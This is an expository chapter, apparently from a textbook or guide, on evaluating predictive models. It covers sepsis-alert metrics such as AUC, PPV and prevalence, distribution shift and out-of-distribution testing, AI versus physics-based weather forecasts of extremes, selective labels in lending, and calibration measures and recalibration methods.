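A patient who stays for a week receives several hundred sepsis scores, and testers have to judge the model from them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model in two ways using the same 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals were running version 2 of the model silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment.

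In the first method, each stay counted once. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86.

In the second method, they took the highest score of the past two hours at every hour of a stay from the second onwards, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour after admission and averaged these, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to interrupt staff less often.

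The first method makes the model look better than it is because it uses knowledge nobody has at the time. A nurse looking at a high score on Tuesday doesn't know that the patient will develop sepsis on Thursday, but the tester does and looks only at Thursday's scores. Any false alarms on Tuesday and Wednesday are left out of the results. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since half of them left within 4.7 hours, while half of those with sepsis stayed for 6.8 days or more. Sensitivity and specificity therefore cover different lengths of time, and Tuttle and colleagues conclude that an AUC combining them doesn't correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

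The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the patients. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, inpatients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, while those with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours. Taking each patient's highest score over these periods gave patients without sepsis many more chances of a high score, which probably made the model look worse than it was.

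Muting lowers the AUC further because many patients who develop sepsis set off an alert too early. That alert counts as false, and muting then blocks further alerts during the hours when one would have been correct. A test that ignores muting therefore doesn't measure the performance of the product as used, even though hospitals usually treat muting as a convenience for staff.

Tuttle and colleagues concede that the second method's results depend on how far back testers look for a high score and how far ahead they look for sepsis, and that they are harder to interpret clinically. They think neither method fully solves the problem and that the right one may depend on the setting. They also tested the general version of the model, and expect that training it on local patients would improve it. Averaging the AUCs hour by hour is also a strict test, because it compares patients only with others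 at the same point in their stay. This excludes the easier task of distinguishing new arrivals, who are at higher risk, from patients on their third day. Wong and colleagues, using locally trained models, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for single predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. An AUC of 0.62 is therefore not typical of version 2, although both studies found lower AUCs for single predictions than for whole stays.

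How far ahead testers look has a large effect on PPV. At the Oregon hospital in the four-system study, 2% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, 4% within 12 hours, and 26% at some point in the stay. Only the rule for counting a prediction as correct changed. The appropriate rule depends on what staff do with the output. If an alert sends a nurse to the bedside at once, the four-hour or 12-hour figure describes the nurse's experience. Wong and colleagues suggest that the figure for the whole stay is more relevant if a high score only puts the patient on a watchlist.

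### Why most alerts are false

Even by the generous method, version 2 had a PPV of only 14.5% at Tufts at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. This PPV follows from a sepsis rate of 3.3% of stays, a sensitivity of 62%, and a specificity of 87.6%.

Of the 31,951 stays, 1,049 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 62% of these, or 650. The other 30,902 did not involve sepsis. A specificity of 87.6% means that the model wrongly flagged 12.4% of them, or about 3,832. It therefore flagged 4,482 stays in all, and 650 ÷ 4,482 is 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. In general:

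PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the outcome. When it is low, the second term in the brackets dominates, which is why PPV was so low in the earlier example of a ward with few sepsis cases. Prevalence also explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity of the four health systems but a lower PPV than Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon.

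The formula correctly predicts PPV from a new hospital's prevalence only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and often they do not. Among Tufts patients over 69, prevalence was 7.0%, about twice the overall figure. With the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a PPV of 27% for this group, but the actual PPV was 13.7% because specificity was only 67.8%. Older patients are more often ill in ways that resemble sepsis, which may be why the model wrongly flagged so many of them. Among patients under 34, only 0.7% had sepsis, but the PPV was 22.9%. The model rarely flagged anyone in this group, and it missed about two thirds of the cases.

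A PPV measured in one hospital or mix of patients is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in another. A company that sells a model should report prevalence, sensitivity and specificity along with PPV, and buyers should measure all four on their own cases.

### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the definition of sepsis matters by scoring one set of predictions against three definitions. Studies of different hospitals can't show this, because the patients differ as well. After training version 2 locally on Sepsis-3, they ran it silently on 198,494 hospital stays and emergency visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States.

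| Definition | Main purpose | Share of stays with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUC under SEP-1, but its alerts were more likely to be right under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on the definition. The number of sepsis cases also varied about 2.5-fold between definitions, so a hospital that judges itself by SEP-1 but buys a model trained on Sepsis-3 will get many alerts for patients who never appear in its quality reports.

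Dutta and colleagues also tested whether version 2 only detects sepsis that doctors already suspect. They report no significant decline in performance when they counted only predictions from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. That holds under Sepsis-3 for cutoffs based on orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. But when they cut off predictions at the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This matters because lactate was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. The lower AUC may partly reflect a change in which patients were compared, since another measure of the model's precision rose at the same time. Even so, the evidence that version 2 gives doctors new information is weaker than the headline result suggests.

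A company can avoid much of this trouble by writing down the outcome and the unit before it sees any results. For an alert that sends nurses to patients each hour, the outcome might be sepsis in the next 12 hours, and the unit might be each alert that a nurse would see, after muting, for a patient not yet being treated for infection. Results for other definitions are still useful, because a model that does well under only one definition may have learned its quirks.

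### Sale prices as noisy ground truth

A house's sale price is an exact, recorded number, but it partly reflects circumstances peculiar to the sale, including who happened to buy. *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark for Automated Valuation* (2026) expresses this as P = V + ε, where P is the sale price, V is the price to expect given everything known about the house and the market before the sale, and ε is the part due to the particular buyer and the negotiation. ε averages zero and can't be predicted from anything known before the sale. An automated valuation model can at best estimate V, so even a perfect one would have some error when scored against P.

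Suppose, for illustration, that ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the price. An AVM whose own errors were equally large and unrelated to ε would have a median error of 4.8% and a P10 of 84%. Eliminating all of the AVM's own errors would reduce the median error only to 3.4% and raise P10 to 95%.

Nobody knows the size of ε, but the article offers some evidence that it matters. It compares an AVM's estimates for houses sold in Auckland in 2024 with the sale prices and with the city council's valuations. A language model inferred the buyers' gender from their names. After adjustment for house features, the gap between estimate and sale price differed by about 7% to 9% between single buyers and mixed-gender groups of buyers. There was little or no difference in the gap between the estimates and the council's valuations, which valuers produce without knowing who will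 buy.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the buyer from that of the house. Its data lack details such as renovation quality, and different kinds of buyers may choose houses that differ in those details. A better AVM could remove that part of the error. The estimates also date from early 2024 and the council's valuations from May, while the sales took place throughout the year, so market movements may have widened the gaps between these figures and the sale prices.

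The article recommends judging AVMs mainly against professional valuations when their purpose is to estimate market value by appraisal standards. This removes the noise from individual buyers, but valuers and AVMs rely on much the same information, so they can make the same mistakes, such as missing a damp basement that every visitor notices. Agreement between them would then look like accuracy. A company that buys houses, or a lender that has to sell a repossessed one, will receive a sale price and not an appraisal. It therefore still needs to know how far its estimates fall from actual prices, including the error that no model can remove.

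## Testing on data unlike the training data

A held-out test measures how well a model does on more cases from the same source as its training data. In a product, the model will soon be used on other cases, such as next year's houses, the patients of a newly signed hospital, or borrowers who came through a different advertisement. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases developers built a model on and the cases it handles in use. An out-of-distribution test estimates the effect of a shift by scoring the model on cases chosen to differ from its training data in a particular way, such as coming from a later period or another site.

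### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs, Y for the outcome, and P(X, Y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. There are two ways to break this down:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with the same inputs, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with the same outcome. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), an article on software for comparing medical data sets, defines three kinds of shift according to which part of the data's distribution changes.

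When only the inputs change, their distribution, P(X), is different, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. This can happen when a company that built an automated valuation model (AVM) on suburban houses starts using it to value farmhouses. Real models learn P(Y | X) well only where they have many examples, so the AVM may be less accurate for farmhouses, although a model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would be just as good for them.

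The overall rate of an outcome, P(Y), can change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose a pattern of card spending is 20 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. If 1% of all payments are fraudulent, about 17% of payments with this pattern are. If the overall rate doubles to 2%, that share rises to 29%, although fraudulent and honest payments look the same as before. The model still ranks payments correctly, but its probabilities are too low until someone corrects them for the new rate.

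The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), can change. For example, when mortgage rates rise, the same house sells for less. A model can't learn the new relation from old data, and the inputs may look normal. Whether a shift counts as a changed relation or a changed input depends on which inputs the model uses. If the mortgage rate is one of them, the rise is a changed input, but including it helps only if the training data cover periods with high rates.

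A fault in a company's software can look like a change in its customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but nobody has become more likely to leave. The two cases need different responses, and the company can't tell them apart from the inputs alone.

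### Four kinds of test

The simplest out-of-distribution test scores a model on data from after its training period. A lender might train a model on loans made up to 2021 and test it on loans from 2023. This resembles real use, since a released model always works on cases later than its training data. The Federal Reserve lists such "out-of-time" testing among the usual checks on a bank's model. However, the test covers only the changes that occurred in that later period. An automated valuation model that did well in a calm year could still fail in a crash. Repeating the test with successively later cut-off dates, as is done with forecasting models, gives a more useful range of results, especially if one cut-off falls just before an upheaval such as the 2008 financial crisis.

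Block cross-validation, which holds out one group of related cases at a time, also works as an out-of-distribution test if each group is a whole hospital, region or type of customer. Fernández-Narro and colleagues present software that trains a model on each site or period and scores it on all the others. External validation is stricter, because it tests the finished model on data from an organisation or place that supplied none of the training data.

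The number of sites matters more here than the number of cases, as the Epic sepsis model's uneven results between hospitals suggest. If a new site comes from the same pool as the n sites already tested, the model is equally likely to perform worst at any of the n + 1 sites. The chance that it performs worst at the new one is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 25% after three sites and 5% after 19. A hospital in another country may not belong to the same pool, and then the calculation doesn't apply.

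Subgroup tests are used to find large errors that an average hides. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compares Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, with traditional models on typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, which are among those where warnings matter most. A subgroup test works only if someone thinks of the group beforehand and the data contain enough cases from it.

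In the last kind of test, developers alter the inputs but not the outcomes. Leest and colleagues simulated the music service's software fault by setting the activity figures of a random half of users to zero. Altered inputs can also reveal that a model relies on a cue that will not hold in use. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determined its category, but its colour also matched the category in the training data. The model relied on colour more as the researchers made the match more reliable. When colour matched in 98% of training cases, the model's accuracy was close to 99% on the training data but 14% on test data where colour usually indicated the wrong category. A model that used only shape scored about 85% on both.

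The reversal in that simulation is extreme, but milder versions occur with photographs. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting buses and trucks. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type raised the accuracy for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same link, but lowered it by 21% on images without it. A company that ran only the first test would have chosen the model that was less accurate on images without the link.

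A test with altered inputs can show what a fault would do, but not how likely the fault is. Passing the test gives little evidence of how the model would handle faults nobody simulated.

### How far a good ordinary score carries over

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, brought together ten data sets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model detects tumours in images of tissue. The standard model was right on about 93% of new images from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but on only about 70% of images from another hospital. In another data set, a model predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews. Its average accuracy for reviewers absent from the training data was about 72%, but for the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy it was about 54%.

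The tumour result no longer reflects what models can do. Later methods reached more than 90% at the unseen hospital, some by varying the colours of the tissue stain during training, since hospitals stain their samples differently. But the developers of these methods already knew which hospital was the test and how it differed. Their results show that developers can fix a shift they know about, which is weaker evidence that a model will work at the next hospital.

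Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on unfamiliar data. The relationship was strong for photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and it held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. A developer can therefore often pick the better model from scores on familiar data, but those scores don't show whether it is good enough on unfamiliar data. If two models score 90% and 85% on familiar data and 70% and 62% on unfamiliar data, the ranking holds but both may be too inaccurate to use.

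The relationship was weaker for some artificially degraded images and for the tumour data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) later found real data sets where it reversed, so that models that scored better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

Most commercial predictions use tables of figures, not images. TableShift, by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), covers 15 such tasks, including loan repayment, hospital readmission and sepsis. Accuracy on unfamiliar data again rose with accuracy on familiar data, and the drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar data was closely related to how much the outcome rate had changed. Methods designed to withstand changes in the data reduced this drop but also lowered accuracy on familiar data.

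Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) then tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. The most common kind of shift was a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and under it, accuracy on familiar data often failed to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. The benchmark results are therefore least reassuring for the kind of shift that probably matters most to a company selling credit scores or house valuations.

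Limiting a model to inputs that cause the outcome, as the colour simulation might suggest, can make it perform worse. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tried this on 16 tabular tasks, and in every one the model with all available inputs did better, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Inputs that don't cause the outcome often carry information that remains useful in another place. A company should therefore test whether removing a suspect input helps.

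### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same design, training data and test score and still behave differently after release. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models training will produce. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce models that fit the data equally well but rely on different cues. An ordinary test can't distinguish these models because the cues lead to the same predictions on familiar cases.

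D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers had almost identical scores on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of degraded image, such as pixelated ones. They found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, which performed equally well on images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

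A company needs to decide what else the product requires, such as working with a new camera, and test for that directly, because adding more cases of the same kind to its test won't show whether the model meets those requirements. It should also test the exact version it plans to release, since retraining on the same data may produce a model with the same score on the ordinary test but a different weakness. Training several versions from different starting points shows how large these differences are.

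### Weather forecasts beyond the record

Weather forecasting offers unusually good evidence about how models handle unfamiliar cases, because the outcome of every forecast is known within days and records go back decades. Traditional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. AI models, which companies such as Google now offer commercially, learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Their average scores are at least as good as those of traditional models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google's GraphCast beat the main forecast of ECMWF, the European weather centre, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

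In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 weather data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, then tested them on 20 storms of Category 5, the most destructive. These versions forecast everyday weather about as well as versions trained on the full data, but they predicted that the storms would stop strengthening at about the intensity of the strongest ones in their training data. A control version with as much data removed at random did not have this problem. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of the Category 5 storms there, evidently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

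The first large study of real record-breaking weather also favoured physics-based forecasts. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 when the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its record for that month since 1979. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with many neighbouring places counted separately. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast over the whole year, but the physics-based forecast was better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

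Two studies from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI models can't forecast records. The three models each give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average squared or absolute error, which pulls the forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city has an equal chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C tomorrow, and its record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even if the model has estimated the odds correctly. ECMWF's single forecast represents one possible course of the weather, so it can be 42°C. A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome.

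*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For forecasts of heat records three days ahead, the Brier score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than ECMWF's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought that share for ECMWF down to about the same level as WeatherNext 2's, but ECMWF's Brier score remained worse.

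The results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead and sometimes fell behind. They did better again against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the records at those stations were hotter than any forecast in the ensembles. A company that sells heat warnings could reasonably prefer these models, but it should tell customers that the models miss many local records.

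*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, mainly against ERA5. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI model was clearly worse. Better scores did not always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from cases where no record fell and it had given a record a lower probability than ECMWF's ensemble had. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they give little help to a city that wants to know how hot a record day will be. Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the single-forecast comparison for 2020. The ranking for temperature records depended on which data set they used as the truth, but the physics-based model had smaller errors on observed wind records with either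 one.

None of this shows that AI models can extrapolate, because a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Their training data contained similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more, and the study found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. FuXi, with similar training data, predicted less than 33 mm.

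AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved. Messori and colleagues reviewed only peer-reviewed studies and found that AI models predicted a cyclone's track well but tended to underestimate its strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that Google trained partly on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. The earlier underestimates of strength were therefore at least partly due to how the models were trained and designed.

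The October studies are good evidence for using AI ensembles to forecast record heat, but both cover only 2022. The case for relying on AI ensembles alone to forecast record winds is much weaker.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This problem is called selective labels, because past decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the lender accepts 6,000, and 300 of those default, or 5%. If the lender had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if all 4,000 rejected applicants had repaid, to 43%, if none had. A held-out test can't narrow this range, because no part of the data contains outcomes for the rejected applicants.

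The gap between the test data and the cases a model will face matters most when the model would accept people whom the old process rejected. Suppose loan officers accepted applicants with a short credit history only after a reassuring interview, and 4% of these borrowers defaulted. The interviews don't appear in the data, so a model learns that applicants with short histories are low risks, and a test on past loans confirms it. If the lender drops the interviews and relies on the model, it will also accept the applicants whom the officers would have turned away.

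The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally reject. If it makes 400 such loans and 15% default, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. With loans of $5,000, the 60 defaults could cost up to $300,000. A cheaper option is to check how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this leaves out everyone who couldn't get a loan elsewhere, and those who did may have had different terms. Otherwise, the lender can use the model only for the kinds of applicant it already accepts.

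### Limiting where the model is used

A company can reduce the harm from shifts by stating a range of use, meaning the cases for which it has test evidence. For an AVM, this might specify the regions, property types and price bands, which records must be available, and how recent the last test must be. The Federal Reserve's guidance advises banks to consider further analysis before they extend a model beyond its original purpose. The software should enforce the range, because a user who asks for the value of a houseboat may not read the documentation.

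Written limits can't anticipate every unusual input, so companies also use detectors to flag unfamiliar ones. A simple detector checks whether each input falls within the range of the training data. Others measure the distance to the most similar training cases, or check whether several trained models give different predictions. More elaborate methods use a model to estimate how probable an input is, but they can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that such models, when trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training data.

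Unfamiliar inputs also don't always lead to a wrong prediction. Two models forecast the Dubai storm well, although its combination of wind and humidity was new to the local training data. The wind and humidity were each within the range of that data, so checking one measurement at a time would have found nothing unprecedented. Forecasts can also fail after starting from familiar inputs. In the FourCastNet experiment, some forecasts began from such inputs while the storm was still weak, and failed only as it grew. A detector for unfamiliar inputs also can't recognise a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs look the same as before.

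When a detector flags a case as unlike the training data, or the model's own probability is close to the decision threshold, the product can refer the case to a person instead of answering. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. If it refers the 2,000 most doubtful cases, which contain 300 of the errors, its error rate on the rest falls from 5% to 2.5%. Referral reduces total errors only if people make fewer than 300 errors on those 2,000 cases, which are likely to be hard for them too. A shift in the data may also produce far more referrals than the staff can handle.

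Letting a model decline doubtful cases can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found on five image and text datasets that it often widened accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy even fell on the cases the model answered, because it was confident in wrong answers. Companies should therefore report, for each important group, both the error rate and the share of cases the model answers. Otherwise a vendor of automated home valuations could improve its published accuracy just by declining to value rural homes.

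### The limits of any set of tests

No finite set of tests covers every future shift in the data. Two models can make the same predictions on every test case and different predictions on the next one, and the test results don't show which is right. The Federal Reserve similarly acknowledges in its guidance that substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

Companies can foresee many of the shifts that damage products, such as a planned move into a new region, new scanners at a hospital, changes in interest rates, and broken data feeds. Tests can rule out a model that fails under one of these conditions, often inexpensively and before any customer has relied on it. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it covers only the tested conditions, but it is still useful if those conditions are the likely ones.

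This reply works well for changed inputs and changed outcome rates, because developers can usually find or construct examples of them. It works less well when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, because the change may have no precedent in the data. For example, a lender can't test an automated valuation model (AVM) on a housing crash in a town that has never had one, but it can reduce its risk by lending a smaller share of the estimated value there.

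## Calibration and stated uncertainty

A lender that can't rule out large errors can still make sensible decisions if it knows how likely they are. Many models produce estimates of their uncertainty, either as a probability, such as a 20% risk of default, or as a range of likely sale prices. These estimates can be wrong even when the model ranks cases well, so a company needs to test them separately.

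### Calibration and ranking

Let f(X) be the probability that a model gives for a case with inputs X, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

If a model is well calibrated, the outcome should occur in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%. Calibration applies to groups of cases, so if one patient with a stated risk of 20% develops sepsis, that doesn't show that the 20% was wrong.

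A model can meet the definition of calibration without telling cases apart. The table compares three sets of probabilities for the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Probabilities stated | AUC | Sepsis cases implied | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 5% or 1%, as in the original example | 0.84 | 51 | 0.0402 |
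| 5% for everyone | 0.50 | 50 | 0.0475 |
| 90%, 15% or 3% | 0.84 | 153 | 0.0795 |

The constant forecast is the calibrated model described earlier that doesn't help in choosing whom to examine. The model in the last row, which triples the original probabilities, ranks the patients exactly as well as the original, but a hospital that planned for 153 cases would have about three times the staff it needed.

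*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a case of good ranking with bad calibration. A language model stated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometry. The stated chances averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Their AUC was 0.71, so the model's owner could reasonably use them to decide which problems to try first. The owner could not reasonably use them to promise a customer a particular number of solutions.

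### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

To draw a reliability diagram, testers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, they plot the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie close to the diagonal, and points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high. In the study of open problems, every point was below the diagonal. The model solved 5% of the problems it gave a 50% to 59% chance of solving, and 18% of those it gave a 70% to 79% chance. The 18% figure comes from only 17 problems, so a diagram should also show how many cases are in each bin.

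The Brier score puts calibration and the ability to separate cases into one number. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is q and a model states p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call scores with this property "proper". The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability is correct.

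The score for a whole test splits in the same way, into calibration error and refinement error. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency among cases given that probability. The refinement error is the average of observed frequency × (1 − observed frequency), which is smaller when the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones. In the table, the original and tripled probabilities have the same refinement error, 0.0402, but tripling adds a calibration error of 0.0393. The constant forecast has no calibration error, but its refinement error is 0.0475. The original model's refinement error is 0.0073 lower because it tells patients apart, and weather forecasters often call this difference the model's resolution.

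A Brier score is hard to interpret without the outcome rate. The constant forecast's score of 0.0475 is low only because sepsis is uncommon. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring the percentage improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it to test language models on prediction-market questions. In the sepsis example, the skill score is 15% for the original probabilities and −67% for the tripled ones, so the tripled probabilities are less accurate than the constant forecast.

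### Expected calibration error

The most common single measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The ECE is 0.1 percentage points for the original sepsis probabilities and 10.3 points for the tripled ones.

The bins can hide errors because, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out, opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0 to 10% have a stated risk of 2% and a true risk of 8%, and the other half have the reverse. The average stated risk and the average true risk are both 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every stated risk in it is wrong.

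Changing the number of bins can also change the ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a general-knowledge test differed by about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20. The model mostly stated its confidence as 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin.

The expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be higher on a smaller test set, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by chance, and the ECE averages the absolute differences, so they don't cancel across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the ECE with ten bins would be about 3 points on 1,000 cases and 1 point on 10,000. If one vendor reports 1 point on 10,000 cases and another reports 3 points on 1,000, the first vendor's model may therefore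 be no better calibrated than the second's.

With more bins, fewer opposite errors cancel out within a bin, but each bin has fewer cases, so chance differences between stated probabilities and outcomes bias the measure more. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to use the cube root of the number of cases, so that eight times as many cases would only double the number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second model to predict outcomes from the stated probabilities.

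Even with these refinements, a low calibration error is not sufficient. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 methods of making yes-or-no predictions, and the one that ranked best on a measure related to the ECE predicted the base rate for every case. A company should also look at the Brier score and the reliability diagram.

### Three ways to recalibrate a model

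A company can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. It collects cases with known outcomes that the developers didn't use for training, and learns a rule that turns each stated probability p into a corrected probability q. It then needs a third set of cases to test the corrected probabilities. The usual rules work with the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Platt scaling fits a straight line:

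logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

The number a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. Because there are only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred cases can be enough, but a straight line can't correct every pattern of error.

Temperature scaling has only one number, T:

logit(q) = logit(p) ÷ T

If T is 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%, while 50% stays at 50%. A T above 1 suits a model that is too confident in both directions. It would not correct the tripled sepsis probabilities, because it lowers the 90% but raises the 15% and 3%, which are already too high.

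Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability does not fall as the stated probability rises. It sorts cases by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose three groups of 100 cases have stated risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the outcome occurs in 8%, 25% and 15% of them. The last two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 20%. It can correct a wide range of errors, but with few cases it may merge groups that really differ or fit differences that are due to chance.

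Platt scaling with a positive b and temperature scaling leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did here. No rule of this kind can reduce the refinement error, because it uses only the stated probability and adds no information about the case. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, therefore judge recalibration by how much the Brier score falls on new cases. Any fall must come from better calibration, and the change in score also includes any loss in the model's ability to separate cases.

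### Whether current models need recalibration

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected much of the overconfidence. Developers still often cite this result as a reason to recalibrate any modern model. The result holds up fairly well for images, but recent evidence for it is much weaker for tabular data, which most commercial predictions use.

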